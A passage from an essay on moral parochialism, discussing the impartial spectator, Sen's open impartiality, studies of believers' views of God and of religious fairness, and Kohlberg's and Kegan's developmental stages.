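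Bennett's example of someone who changed his principles is the English poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and became something close to a pacifist. Owen wrote about watching a man choke to death in a gas attack, and said that nobody who had seen it could go on telling children that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. What he saw aroused feelings that he couldn't reconcile with that saying, and he didn't need a new moral theory to reject it.

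Sympathy doesn't always win, though, and Bennett gives two examples. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi death camps, told SS generals that their achievement was to have carried out mass murder and "remained decent fellows". He seems to have felt some pity and regarded it as a temptation to overcome, and his doctor attributed his nausea and stomach convulsions to this conflict. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century Calvinist theologian, apparently avoided the conflict. He taught that the saints in heaven will watch the damned burn without pity, because they will know that God has none for them. On Bennett's reading, Edwards could adjust his pity to fit his doctrine, and pity that can be adjusted this way can't act as a check on the doctrine.

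Sympathy can be parochial too. Huck feels for Jim because they have shared a raft, but he has never met Jim's children and feels more for the stranger who owns them. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, asks readers to consider the novel's last chapters, known as the evasion. Tom Sawyer devises an absurdly complicated plan to free Jim from a locked hut, and Huck goes along with it while Jim stays chained up for weeks for Tom's fun. Huck sometimes complains that the plan is impractical, but if his pity on the river had taught him what slavery was, he would have objected to what the plan does to Jim.

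Bennett refuses to give his sympathies "a blank cheque". He thinks a mother should hand her screaming child over to the doctor, and that a soldier sickened by what he saw in the Second World War was still right to fight on the Allied side. But each of us has to decide, case by case, whether the principle or the feeling should give way, and we will use our own standards to do it. Bennett accepts this, and says it is incoherent to call one's own present morality bad, just as it is incoherent to say "I believe this, but it is false". Yet anyone sensible assumes that some of her beliefs are false, even though she can't say which, and so she has a reason to stay open to correction, in morality as elsewhere. We can't list our own blind spots, and the parochialism argument is correct on that point, but it doesn't follow that we can do nothing about them.

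### Asking people farther away

Some humanists admit the problem. Ilhan Kokor, in The Humanist's *Is Ethics Ethical?* (2026), writes that human judgment doesn't become unbiased "merely because it is secular or well intentioned". Kokor recommends general rules as one safeguard, since people are remarkably good at finding reasons to bend a rule when it suits them. Kokor also warns that a rule can be too coarse. In Kant's example, a murderer at the door asks where your friend is hiding, and following a strict duty of truthfulness would help the murderer.

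Rules protect well against favouring oneself, but not against a prejudice that everyone in the community has written into them. Huck already thought he was making a wrongful exception for a friend, and if he had followed the rules better, Jim would have gone back to Miss Watson.

Adam Smith suggested another safeguard in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He said that to judge our own conduct, we have to imagine how it would look to an impartial spectator, someone who understands the situation but has no stake in it. Smith thought that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow would lie awake tonight, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed up all of China. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those lives to save his finger. His feelings are still as lopsided as before, but he has seen how his choice would look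 to somebody else.

The obvious objection is that people learn to imagine spectators from the people around them, so a spectator imagined in Missouri would probably hold opinions common in Missouri. Smith was aware of something like this, and noted that the ancient Greeks were so used to leaving unwanted babies out to die that even Plato and Aristotle approved of it.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, built a theory of impartiality on this part of Smith's thought. Bréban and Gilardone (2020) trace Sen's use of Smith from a 2002 article to the fuller account in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), which has a chapter called "Closed and Open Impartiality". Impartiality is closed when the members of a group are fair to one another but consult only one another, and open when they also have to consider how things look to people elsewhere. Sen mainly criticises John Rawls, who asked what principles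 the members of a society would choose if they didn't know their own place in it. Sen objects that this method removes each member's bias towards herself, but not the prejudices that all the members share.

In Huck's county, the two kinds of impartiality can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose its white citizens meet to choose a rule about runaway slaves, and none of them knows whether she will be a rich planter or a widow who owns one man. They might well agree that everyone must return every runaway, whoever the owner is. Miss Watson would then get the same protection as the planter, so the rule is fair among the people who chose it.

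Now suppose the citizens must also answer Jim, and a visitor from England, which had voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of its empire. Jim can tell them what the rule does to his family. The visitor has nothing to gain or lose, but he can report that a country can give up slavery without collapsing, and he can ask why Jim's interests don't count. If the citizens have no good answer, they should give up the rule. They have a reason to listen to Jim because the rule affects him, and to the visitor because he may have noticed something they haven't, and Sen thinks both kinds of reason matter.

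Rawls would certainly have counted Jim as a member of the society, so the example is an objection to closed procedures in general, not to Rawls's theory. His dispute with Sen is about people in other countries, and *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality* (2025) argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality.

Open impartiality also relies on moral commitments that people already have. The citizens could have consulted slaveholders in Cuba or Brazil, where slavery lasted until the 1880s, and been reassured. Sen would say that they should weigh arguments rather than count foreigners, but they would weigh them using the conception of goodness they already have. The English visitor has his own prejudices and may see nothing wrong with how his country governs India. Above all, the citizens have to accept that they owe Jim an answer. Someone who denies this can listen to him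 politely and learn nothing, and no amount of opinion from abroad would move a person like Sharon Street's Caligula. So outsiders can supply facts and objections that a community lacks, but its members already need some decency to use them.

### God's opinions and the believer's

Relying on God's view of goodness doesn't free a believer from this problem, though she may feel that it does. If there is a God who sees everything, God's standard is not local, but she still has to find out what God thinks, and she might get it wrong in the same way that other people get things wrong. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, whom *The faces of God in America* quotes, voiced this suspicion in the sixth century BC when he said that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses.

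Nicholas Epley and his colleagues tested a modern version of this in seven studies, reported in *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009). In the first four, they asked participants what they themselves, God and other people thought about a social or ethical issue. According to the University of Chicago's summary, the participants included Boston rail commuters, students and a nationally representative American sample, and the other people included Bill Gates, George W. Bush and the average American. Participants' own views correlated more strongly with those they attributed to God than with those they attributed to anyone else.

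A believer can reasonably reply that her opinions match God's in the surveys because she takes them from him. The next two studies were designed to address this reply by first changing people's own opinions. In one, participants wrote a speech for or against the death penalty and delivered it to a video camera, an exercise that tends to shift the speaker's own view. Their estimates of God's view shifted too, although his view had presumably stayed the same during the session. Their estimates of other people's views did not consistently shift.

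In the last study, the researchers scanned people's brains. Thinking about God's beliefs activated many of the same regions as thinking about one's own, and thinking about another person's beliefs produced a more distinct pattern. This is weaker evidence than the speeches, because someone who had thoroughly absorbed her church's teaching might show the same overlap.

The researchers compared the result to a faulty compass, which points people further in whatever direction they are already facing. They also said that what people take to be God's view may still guide them when they are unsure of their own. The experiments made small changes to opinions over a short time, in a country where believers can find a church to suit almost any politics. They show that asking oneself what God would think is a poor way to check one's own opinion, but not that believers never learn anything from God.

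Later work by Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2018) points in a similar direction. It extended the research to moral beliefs and to children, and noted that even adults often revert to thinking of God's mind as if it were human. In a 2012 survey, Lee Ross, Yphtach Lelkes and Alexandra Russell asked American Christians what Jesus would think about current political issues. Liberals' and conservatives' answers were nearly as far apart as their own opinions, which fits Epley's findings. But conservatives conceded that Jesus would be to their left on taxing the rich and the treatment of immigrants, and liberals conceded that he would be to their right on abortion and gay marriage. Their idea of Jesus evidently didn't come entirely from their own opinions.

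### How far religious concern extends

Parochialism can also mean putting the interests of one's own group first. Religion might reduce this, since it can give strangers a reason to treat each other as brothers. It might also make it worse, if believers then see everyone else as an outsider.

Lang, Purzycki and colleagues (2019) ran the largest experimental test, reported in *Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies*. They recruited 2,228 people, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius and Buddhists in Tyva, a republic in southern Siberia. At each site, they chose a god who cared about how people treat one another and asked participants whether that god watches and punishes people.

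Participants then played one of two games, and a few played both. In the first, a player alone in a room had 30 coins and two cups, perhaps one for herself and one for a stranger of her own religion in a distant village. For each coin, she chose a cup and rolled a two-coloured die. One colour meant she should put the coin in the chosen cup, and the other meant she should put it in the other cup. Nobody could catch her cheating, but honest players should average about 15 coins in each cup. In the second game, players divided ten coins between two cups however they liked.

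People who thought their god watched and punished were fairer to distant strangers of the same religion. In the first game, each coin went either to the stranger or to someone closer. The odds that the stranger got it were 26% higher at the highest score for belief in such a god than at the lowest when the alternative was the player, and 22% higher when it was fellow believers nearby. In the second game, stronger belief went with up to 1.25 more coins for the stranger when players divided the coins between the stranger and themselves, and up to 0.89 more when they divided them between the stranger and the local group.

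The results for people of other religions were mixed. In the die game, belief in a punishing god made no reliable difference to how players divided coins between themselves and an outsider. In the second game, it was associated with giving outsiders up to 1.23 coins more, but this result depended on which other factors the analysis included. When players had to choose between a distant fellow believer and an outsider, they slightly favoured the fellow believer, but this could easily have been chance. Players at Christian sites seemed to favour the outsider, though Lang and colleagues warn that they would need larger samples to be sure.

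These findings are mostly correlations. The researchers also reminded some participants of their god before they played, using images, objects or a temple setting. The reminders made no clear difference to how people treated distant fellow believers, but seemed to make them slightly more generous to outsiders, which nobody had predicted. The outsiders did not belong to groups in open conflict with the players, so the study provides little evidence about how people treat enemies. It also compares believers who picture their god differently, so it can't show whether an atheist would have been fairer than any of them.

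Saroglou, Delpierre and Dernelle (2004), in *Values and religiosity*, compared the values of more and less religious people by combining results from 21 samples in 15 countries, with 8,551 people in all. Nearly all the studies used a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which people rate 56 values as guiding principles. It separates benevolence, which includes helpfulness, honesty and loyalty towards people one is close to, from universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. More religious people rated benevolence slightly higher (a correlation of 0.14) and universalism slightly lower (−0.09). Religiosity correlated much more strongly with valuing tradition (0.45).

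A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people, so it can't support much of a case against religion. The correlation also varied widely by place, averaging −0.26 in the Mediterranean countries, including Israel and Turkey, and −0.01 in the rest. The researchers suggest that economic development may matter, and also point out that Greece, Italy, Spain and Portugal each had one dominant religion, whereas believers in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands lived alongside people of other churches or none. The data come from the 1990s, mostly from Catholics and often from students, and they record what people say they value. They also can't show whether religion changes people's values or attracts people who already hold those values.

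The pattern has lasted. Saroglou and Craninx (2021), in *Religious Moral Righteousness Over Care*, reviewed values research covering 42 samples and more than 22,000 people and again found a weak link with benevolence and none with universalism. They also combined 45 studies, mostly American, of what people consider morally important. The kind of religiosity made a big difference:

| | Care for others | Fairness |
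|---|---|---|
| General religiosity | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Fundamentalism | 0.00 | −0.13 |
| Spirituality | 0.30 | 0.19 |

A critic who says that religion makes people parochial would therefore have to say which religion and where. The same figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim that having a God to answer to reliably turns people's attention to the whole of humanity.

### Correction by a text or by a critic

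The best religious reply is that believers can consult scriptures and traditions instead of guessing at God's opinions, and the words of these stay the same whatever a reader would like them to be. Bartolomé de las Casas was a Spanish priest in Cuba who lived off the forced labour of Indigenous people. In 1514, while preparing a sermon, he came across a passage in the book of Ecclesiasticus which says that taking away a poor man's living is killing him. He gave up his labourers and spent the next fifty years campaigning against the cruelty of the Spanish conquest. The passage went against his interests and the opinions of most Spaniards he knew. In Sen's terms, it gave him the view of someone from a distant society, seventeen centuries earlier.

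But Las Casas had been a priest for several years before the passage struck him. By then he had seen Spanish soldiers massacre villagers in Cuba, and a Dominican friar had refused him absolution because he held Indigenous labourers. At one stage he also suggested that the colonists import African slaves instead, a proposal he later bitterly regretted. Slaveholders in the American South read the same Bible and found support for slavery in it. A text can conflict with its reader's views, but her own conception of goodness affects which passages she notices and how she reads them.

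Secular people can get the same kind of correction from living critics, who, unlike a text, can object when someone misreads them and raise problems that no ancient author thought of. But living critics are easy to avoid. An unbeliever can stop reading a critic who annoys her and may not feel that she has betrayed anything, whereas a believer who goes to church every week will hear the awkward passages again whether she wants to or not, and she thinks they have authority over her.

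Institutions can make outside criticism harder to ignore. In the 1970s, sex between men was still a crime in Northern Ireland, and many people there wanted to keep it that way. Jeffrey Dudgeon, a shipping clerk in Belfast, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, where most of the judges came from other countries. The government argued that the law reflected the moral climate of Northern Ireland. In 1981 the court accepted that this was relevant, but decided that it didn't justify criminalizing what adults did in private. The British government changed the law the following year.

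## Kohlberg's stages and the question "Why be moral?"

Critics and courts can correct a person's moral outlook from outside, but the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people also outgrow their outlooks, in the same order everywhere. Children start by thinking about what will happen to them, and some adults end up with principles that cover everyone. If Kohlberg was right, a person's ethics can come to reach beyond the self through ordinary development. But he also thought that the most principled people face the question "Why be moral?", which morality can't answer.

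### Heinz and the drug

Kohlberg gave moral dilemmas to 84 adolescent boys and studied how they reasoned. In the best-known one, Heinz's wife is dying, and a drug might save her. The druggist charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what the ingredients cost him. Heinz can borrow only about half of that, and the druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. The dilemma is whether he should have done that.

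Kohlberg was interested in the reasons people gave, not in whether they said yes or no. He sorted those reasons into six stages, which Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, describe in detail. The answers in this table are invented to fit their descriptions:

| Stage | What matters | "He should steal it" | "He shouldn't steal it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | Avoiding penalties | "He'll get into trouble if he lets her die." | "He'll go to prison." |
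| 2. Exchange | Getting a good deal | "He needs her, and she'd do it for him." | "The druggist has to make a living, and Heinz gains nothing by going to jail." |
| 3. Good relations | Being a good person in the eyes of others | "Any loving husband would." | "His family would be ashamed of him." |
| 4. Social order | Doing one's duty and upholding the law | "He took on a duty to her when he married." | "Society can't work if desperate people ignore the law." |
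| 5. Rights and social contract | Rights that every society should protect | "Her right to live comes before his right to his property." | "Everyone's rights depend on laws that people have agreed to keep." |
| 6. Universal principles | Treating each person as an end | "He should do it for a stranger too, because every life has the same worth." | (Kohlberg expected people at this stage to agree.) |

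Two people who disagree about Heinz can therefore get the same score. Kohlberg had other judges score some of the answers independently, and *Theories of Development* (Crain, 1985) reports that their agreement was high.

Kohlberg called the first two stages preconventional, the next two conventional and the last two postconventional. He thought people move up one stage at a time, when their current way of thinking can't make sense of the problems they meet. A child at Stage 2 may be unable to explain why he should keep a promise to someone who can do nothing for him in return. To reach Stage 3, he has to hold several people's points of view in mind at once.

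The self becomes less central at the higher stages, but it doesn't disappear. People at Stage 3 want to be good in their own eyes, and people at Stage 4 want to keep their self-respect. Even at Stage 6, people follow universal principles partly because they have committed themselves to them. In Charles Taylor's terms, this commitment is part of the "manner" in which they hold the principles, while the "matter", or what the principles are about, is everyone's dignity.

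Huck Finn's guilt about helping Jim escape slavery belongs to the conventional stages. Someone reasoning at Stage 5 would ask whether a just law could make Jim anybody's property.

### Morality before religion

None of the six stages requires belief in God. In *Moral Development, Religious Thinking, and the Question of a Seventh Stage*, Kohlberg and his colleague Clark Power (1981) explain what they think religion adds. Kohlberg recalls a schoolteacher in Cambridge, Massachusetts, who told him not to dare teach morality unless he could say whether there was a heaven and a hell. He and Power reply that morality is autonomous, meaning that nobody can derive moral conclusions from facts of another kind, including facts about God. They cite Socrates' question to Euthyphro and compare "God commands it, so it is right" to an argument from a majority in an opinion poll. The comparison is unfair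 to Robert Adams, who holds that only the commands of a loving God create obligations.

Kohlberg and Power think the main function of religion is to support moral action when people doubt that there is any point in it, rather than to supply moral rules. They propose that each moral stage is necessary but not sufficient for the parallel stage of religious thinking. A person has to have some morality before she can wonder what it rests on, but answering that question takes further beliefs about the world.

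Their interviews illustrate the parallels. At Stage 1, God is like a very large and powerful adult, and one child said that God could "spread himself out". At Stage 2, a child explained, "You be good to God, and he'll be good to you." God becomes a caring friend at Stage 3 and the lawgiver of nature and society at Stage 4. At Stage 5, people see God as a partner in building a community where everyone can be free. Religious crises are common at Stage 2, when God seems to answer prayers inconsistently and children conclude that he is unfair. They couldn't draw that conclusion without already having an idea of fairness.

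This work grew out of research by James Fowler, a Protestant theologian and developmental psychologist who interviewed about 400 people aged between four and eighty. Fowler defined faith as a person's orientation to whatever matters most in their life, which need not be God. He described six stages:

1. Young children pick up images and moods of faith from their families.
2. Older children take religious stories and symbols literally.
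3. Adolescents and many adults hold the beliefs of the people around them, without examining those beliefs as a whole.
4. Some people examine what they have inherited and work out a system of their own.
5. A few, usually over thirty, come to see their own view as partial and find truth in other traditions.
6. Very rarely, someone identifies with all of humanity and all being. Fowler's examples include Gandhi and Mother Teresa.

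In a 1979 dissertation, R. Shulik rated people's moral stages and faith stages independently and found a correlation of .75, where 1 would be a perfect match. But Fowler had included Kohlberg's moral stages in his definitions of the faith stages, so some of the correlation results from the definitions themselves. Kohlberg and Power acknowledge this problem and say that the correlation's meaning is uncertain.

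For their own test, they narrowed Fowler's scheme to religious reasoning and compared the moral and religious stages of 21 people. The two stages matched in 81% of cases, presumably 17 of the 21. The differences were all at Stages 4 and 5, and the moral stage was higher each time.

Kohlberg and Power predicted this, but it is weak evidence. If neither kind of thinking came first, all four differences would still favour morality about one time in sixteen. They had also designed the religious stages to parallel the moral ones and go beyond them, so hardly anyone could have scored higher on religion than on morality. And they had no data on how atheists think about religious questions. Their observation that people at the highest moral stages hold widely differing religious views matters more for secular ethics, although they give no figures for it.

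Fowler thought that faith comes first. He argued that even people who justify their morality by appealing to reason trust in reason and are loyal to it. He may be right, but in this sense atheists have faith too, so his argument doesn't show that morality needs religion.

### Justice in an unjust universe

Someone who keeps asking why she should honor her promises will eventually exhaust the moral reasons and ask why she should be moral at all. Kohlberg and Power take this point from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. They agree with the philosopher F. H. Bradley that the question makes no sense as a request for a reward, because a person who does good only to be rewarded isn't virtuous. But people also ask it in earnest, as Job might have, when they see that the just suffer as much as anyone.

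According to Kohlberg and Power, people at the first five stages can answer the question "Why be moral?" without religion. They can point to punishment, their own needs, other people's approval, their self-respect or role in society, or the protection of their right to pursue happiness. All of these come from living among others, and a person can lose some of them by acting on principle. Kohlberg admired a woman he called Joan, who worked with young people in the care of a court. She let one of them escape to a better home in another state, gave her the bus fare, and lost her job for it.

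Someone at Stage 6 may be sure what justice requires and still ask, "Why be just, in a universe that is largely unjust?" Kohlberg and Power think this leads to the question of why one should live, which is no longer a moral question. Kant's righteous atheist, who sees honest people end up in the same grave as everyone else, is in much the same position.

Kohlberg called a religious outlook that answers the question "Why be moral?" "Stage 7." He meant the name as a metaphor, because the outlook is not a further moral stage and does not change the principles of justice. It begins in despair, when a person sees how small and brief her life is compared with the universe. She then stops looking at herself from that distance and begins to identify with the whole, as if the background of a picture had become its subject. She still knows that she will die, but she values life as a whole and feels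 part of it.

The first example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. He hated war but spent years leading an army, and he forgave people close to him who had betrayed him. He believed that a rational order runs through nature and that all people share in reason, which makes them citizens of a single city. He thought this order included even the accidents that happened to him, and that nobody could stop him from acting justly within it. Kohlberg and Power call him absolutely incorruptible, which is too generous. He ruled an empire that depended on slaves, and officials executed Christians for their faith during his reign. A cosmic perspective evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will apply it to everyone.

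Their other example is a 78-year-old woman they call Andrea Simpson. She grew up a Unitarian and joined the Quakers during the First World War because they shared her pacifism, so her moral conviction came before her choice of church. She later drifted away from religion. Simpson was in her early forties when her mother died, her brother William became psychotic, and she had a breakdown. She studied with an Indian teacher of Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy, and in meditation she came to feel at one with "God, cosmic flow, or reality".

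But Simpson found that this was not enough to help sick people, and William's illness was partly what led her back to the Quakers. She moved to the town where he was in a mental hospital, and on her first visit she knelt to look into his bent face. With no training, she began running groups for other patients too, and later worked for years to improve race relations.

Kohlberg and Power use the Greek word *agape* for her attitude, a love that extends to everyone and doesn't depend on merit. They deny that it competes with justice. *Agape* leads people to do more than justice can demand of them, but they still need fair ways to make decisions. On an overcrowded lifeboat of saints, everyone would volunteer to drown, and they would have to choose who did by a fair method, such as drawing lots.

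Kohlberg and Power admit that Simpson's case doesn't easily fit their claim that moral development comes first. Marcus Aurelius's religion supported principles he already held, but Simpson's gave her moral life a new direction.

They also discuss two philosophers who offer something similar without mysticism. Kant thought that a person who understands the moral law can imagine a perfectly good human being and a community united by virtue alone, and can take these as models without miracles or any experience of union with God. He said that anyone who needs miracles before following such a model lacks faith in virtue.

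The American philosopher John Dewey went further in *A Common Faith* (1934), arguing that ideals have authority over people simply as ideals. He thought that people who insist justice must already be built into the universe lack moral faith, because they have replaced the effort to bring it about with the belief that it exists. Mystical experience could make this worse, he thought, by making people feel that the work is already done. He was willing to apply the word "religious" to anything that gives a person a genuine perspective on life, including a poem or devotion to a cause.

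Kohlberg and Power prefer the more metaphysical systems of Spinoza and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Spinoza's remedy for despair was to love nature as a whole, because everything else we love will perish. Teilhard thought that evolution was moving towards union with a loving God. Near the end of their essay, Kohlberg and Power write that constructing a metaphysics is the only response to the despair behind "Stage 7". This is hard to reconcile with their account of Dewey, in which he responds to that despair without a metaphysics.

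Whether "Stage 7" amounts to religious grounding depends on what it is supposed to provide. A person must already have worked out the principles of justice by reason, so Stage 7 doesn't make them true or show what they are. Martin Luther King Jr., whom Kohlberg often held up as a model, made a stronger claim about what makes laws just when he wrote that an unjust law is one "not rooted in eternal law and natural law". Kohlberg and Power accept only a milder version, in which the moral order and the order of nature share some features.

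Kohlberg and Power do make a strong claim about motive. They doubt that King or Socrates would have faced death so calmly without religious support, and they say that Stage 6 morality "uniquely requires" a religious orientation. But two brave believers don't show how unbelievers face death. If "religious" covers Dewey's faith in ideals, the claim is only that principled people need some larger view of life to keep them going, which atheists can have. If it means a feeling of union with God or the cosmos, they have no evidence that everyone needs it.

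"Stage 7" is therefore best understood as support for a morality that someone already holds. The nurse has a reason to stay without it, because the dying man is frightened whether or not the universe is just. But after a hundred such nights she might need something to keep her from giving up, and some people find that in religion.

### If God commanded theft

Researchers can also test the claim that morality is autonomous by asking religious children whether right and wrong depend on God's word. The psychologist Elliot Turiel had found that young children react very differently to one child hitting another than to someone wearing pajamas to school (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*). In *God's Word, Religious Rules, and Their Relation to Christian and Jewish Children's Concepts of Morality*, Nucci and Turiel (1993) applied this distinction between moral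 and conventional rules to religious rules. They questioned 64 Amish-Mennonite children aged 10 to 16 about four moral rules and seven other rules of their religion, and repeated the basic design with 96 Conservative and Orthodox Jewish children.

The children generally thought that religious authorities could not change the moral rules. They applied these rules to people outside their religion, and thought that an act such as stealing would be wrong even if God had said nothing about it. They did not think this about the other religious rules. They explained the importance of the moral rules in terms of justice and people's welfare. *The Role of Religion in the Domain Theory of Moral Development* (1997), a dissertation on 51 Orthodox Jewish adolescents, reports much the same pattern for typical moral rules.

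It is less clear what children would think if God commanded harm. According to Reinecke and Solomon (2023), in *Children Deny that God Could Change Morality*, Nucci and Turiel put this question to 64 Calvinist children and found that they thought stealing would still be wrong. Kunzman (2003), in *Religion, Ethics and the Implications for Moral Education*, points out that the interviews in a later book by Larry Nucci are less clear-cut. More than 90% of the children thought that moral offences were wrong even for people whose religion had no rule against them, but this doesn't show what they would think if God commanded harm. Cathy, aged ten, said that stealing is wrong because it hurts people, but that it would be all right if God said so. Faith, aged seventeen, was asked about a different kind of God who commanded killing, and replied, "That changes the whole thing. So, I don't know."

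Kunzman argues that the question is confused because it asks these children, who believe that God is perfectly good, to imagine that their God doesn't exist. He concludes that their morality is only partly independent of their religion. This seems right, and it is close to what Adams said about the command to Abraham. But Faith's hesitation also shows that her trust in God's commands depends on her belief that God is good.

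Reinecke and Solomon tested 129 American children aged four to nine. At every age, the children tended to deny that God could make it okay to stomp on someone's foot. Older children were more open to the idea that God could change physical facts, such as whether fire is hotter than snow, so they didn't simply think of God as weak. The researchers admit that some children may have meant that God *wouldn't* change morality, not that he couldn't. They also knew the parents' religion for only about half the sample.

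Religions may differ in how sharply they separate morality from the rest of their rules. Levine, Rottman and colleagues (2021), in *Religious Affiliation and Conceptions of the Moral Domain*, object that earlier researchers had decided in advance what makes a rule moral. They asked adults directly which of their judgments were moral. Mormons and Muslims counted their religious norms as moral, Jews did not, and Hindus didn't seem to draw the same distinction. These results don't contradict the studies of children, because a Muslim can regard prayer as a moral duty and still think that hitting people would be wrong no matter what anyone commanded.

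Together, the studies suggest that many religious children recognize some wrongs without relying on God's commands. The studies can't show what makes those acts wrong, and their results fit Adams's theory and secular realism equally well.

### How well the stages have held up

Research on children also challenges Kohlberg's account. He held that children at Stage 1 equate right with obedience, yet even preschoolers say that a teacher's permission would not make it all right to hurt a classmate. They may understand more about morality than they can put into words when an interviewer asks about Heinz.

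Carol Gilligan, an American psychologist, made the most famous criticism in her book *In a Different Voice* (1982). She argued that Kohlberg had treated a typically male concern with justice and rights as the whole of morality, and neglected an ethic of care and responsibility that suited women's outlook better. His original subjects had all been boys. Later research only partly supports her. According to Snarey and Samuelson, women appeal to care somewhat more often than men in some studies, but the standard scoring system has no significant bias against them. On a related questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, women score very slightly higher than men.

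Snarey and Samuelson nevertheless think that Gilligan was right about care itself, which Kohlberg's dilemmas and scoring manual represent poorly. Kohlberg and Power reply that responsible love belongs to a broader ethical outlook and that people still need principles of fairness when claims conflict. The lifeboat case does require such principles, but much of moral life involves no conflict of claims. When the nurse sits with the dying man after her shift, no one else is claiming her time. Under Kohlberg's theory, we can say that she did more than justice required, but the theory explains little of what was good about it.

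Critics have also asked whether the stages are specific to Western cultures. *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* cites data from over 30 societies in which people went through the stages in the same order but stopped at different points. Snarey and Samuelson report that the first four stages appear in virtually all cultural groups. Researchers have found principled reasoning in every complex society with an elaborate education system, including India, Japan and Taiwan, but some of the principles were missing from Kohlberg's scoring manual. The scoring could therefore be parochial, because a scorer who knew only the manual could mistake reasoning based on an unfamiliar principle for a lower stage.

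Evidence for the order of Kohlberg's stages is mixed. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to rank statements typical of different stages by moral sophistication. The students' rankings matched Kohlberg's order. But in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein gave the Defining Issues Test to 234 people and found no clear order. Some of Kohlberg's successors keep his idea of a shift from conventional to postconventional thinking but describe it in terms of moral schemas.

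Even a perfect sequence of stages wouldn't prove that the later ones are better. Kohlberg knew this, and in the title of one paper he promised to commit the naturalistic fallacy (inferring what ought to be from what is) "and Get Away With It". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* describes how suspicious philosophers were when his research seemed to validate Kant and refute Kant's rivals. Kohlberg's best defence is that higher stages take more people's points of view into account. But this assumes that everyone's point of view matters, which Sharon Street's Caligula would deny.

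People can also reason well and behave badly. Snarey and Samuelson report a reliable link between moral reasoning and conduct, including helping strangers and staying out of trouble with the law, though many other things affect conduct. Their most striking example is from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Kohlberg's interviewers had assessed 26 of the participants and classified some as autonomous, meaning that they reasoned without relying on authority and saw other people as ends in themselves. Whatever their stage, 86% of the autonomous participants refused to continue, which in a group this small could be six people out of seven, compared with none of those who relied on authority.

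The lower and middle stages still usefully describe how people learn to justify their moral views. The evidence is weakest for the highest stages. Snarey and Samuelson call Stage 5 uncommon and Stage 6 "mercurial", and Kohlberg illustrated both with admired individuals such as Socrates and King. "Stage 7" is higher still, and Kohlberg and Power were not sure that Simpson had reached even Stage 6 as a young woman.

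## Kegan's stages and the capacity to examine one's own values

A person can reason well about justice without ever questioning the values she reasons with. Robert Kegan, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, built a theory of human growth around this limit. Kohlberg's stages describe moral reasoning, but Kegan meant the stages in *The Evolving Self* (1982) to describe the whole person, including feelings and relationships. If he is right, many adults can't step back from their own values, so they use those values as their final standard even if they don't intend to.

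### From being something to having it

Kegan distinguishes subject from object. A person is subject to whatever she sees the world through, and she can't examine it. An object is anything she can step back from, think about and control. She grows when something she was subject to becomes an object for her.

In *Developmental Psychology*, Joann Wolski Conn and Walter Conn (1985) trace this process from infancy. A baby at first *is* her reflexes. By the age of two she *has* them, but now she is her impulses. In *Growth Potential*, a review of Kegan's book, Kohn (1983) reports Kegan's view that a small child has tantrums because, when her impulses conflict, she has no self apart from them that could choose. A few years later she can want to hit her brother but decide against it because she would lose her pocket money. She now has her impulses, and is guided by her longer-lasting wants.

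Four of the stages apply to adults. Kegan later renamed some of them:

| Stage | What she is subject to | What she can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial | Her own needs and goals | Her passing impulses |
| Interpersonal (later "socialized") | Her relationships and what others expect of her | Her needs and goals |
| Institutional (later "self-authoring") | Her own system of values | Her relationships |
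| Interindividual (later "self-transforming") | The interplay between different systems | Her system of values |

Suppose a woman in the billing department of a broadband company discovers that the company made up the $6 monthly "government fee" on every bill and keeps the money.

If she is at the imperial stage, which most people leave in adolescence, she thinks about what the discovery means for her. She might say nothing to protect her bonus, or hint to her manager that she would keep quiet in return for a promotion. She knows that the customers have interests too, but she treats those interests as facts to work around.

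At the interpersonal stage, she can put her own interests aside for people she is close to, and their disappointment hurts her directly. Her teammates, who have mortgages, would feel betrayed if she talked, but her father, who pays the fee himself, would be ashamed of her if she didn't. Conn and Conn describe this kind of conflict as one between the self as part of one shared reality and the self as part of another. She has no settled view of her own to decide between them, so she may side with whoever spoke to her last.

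At the institutional stage, she has worked out what she stands for, and she can bear to disappoint both her teammates and her father. Perhaps she has a rule that she never helps to deceive a customer. She tells her manager to drop the fee, and when he refuses, she reports the company and everyone involved in the bills. But a colleague at the same stage might believe just as firmly in loyalty to the firm and defend the fee on principle, because the stage describes how a person holds her values and leaves open what they are.

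At the interindividual stage, she can also question the rule. One of the people who prepared the bills is a trainee who was afraid of losing his job. She can ask whether a rule she adopted to protect customers should decide what happens to him, and whether he or even her manager has noticed something the rule leaves out. She may still report the company, as she could at any of the four stages. Even at the imperial stage, a reward might be enough to make her do it.

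### A value system with nobody to judge it

Conn and Conn compare the institutional self to a bureaucrat who identifies completely with his organization. They write that there is no self "before which the policies of the organization can be brought".

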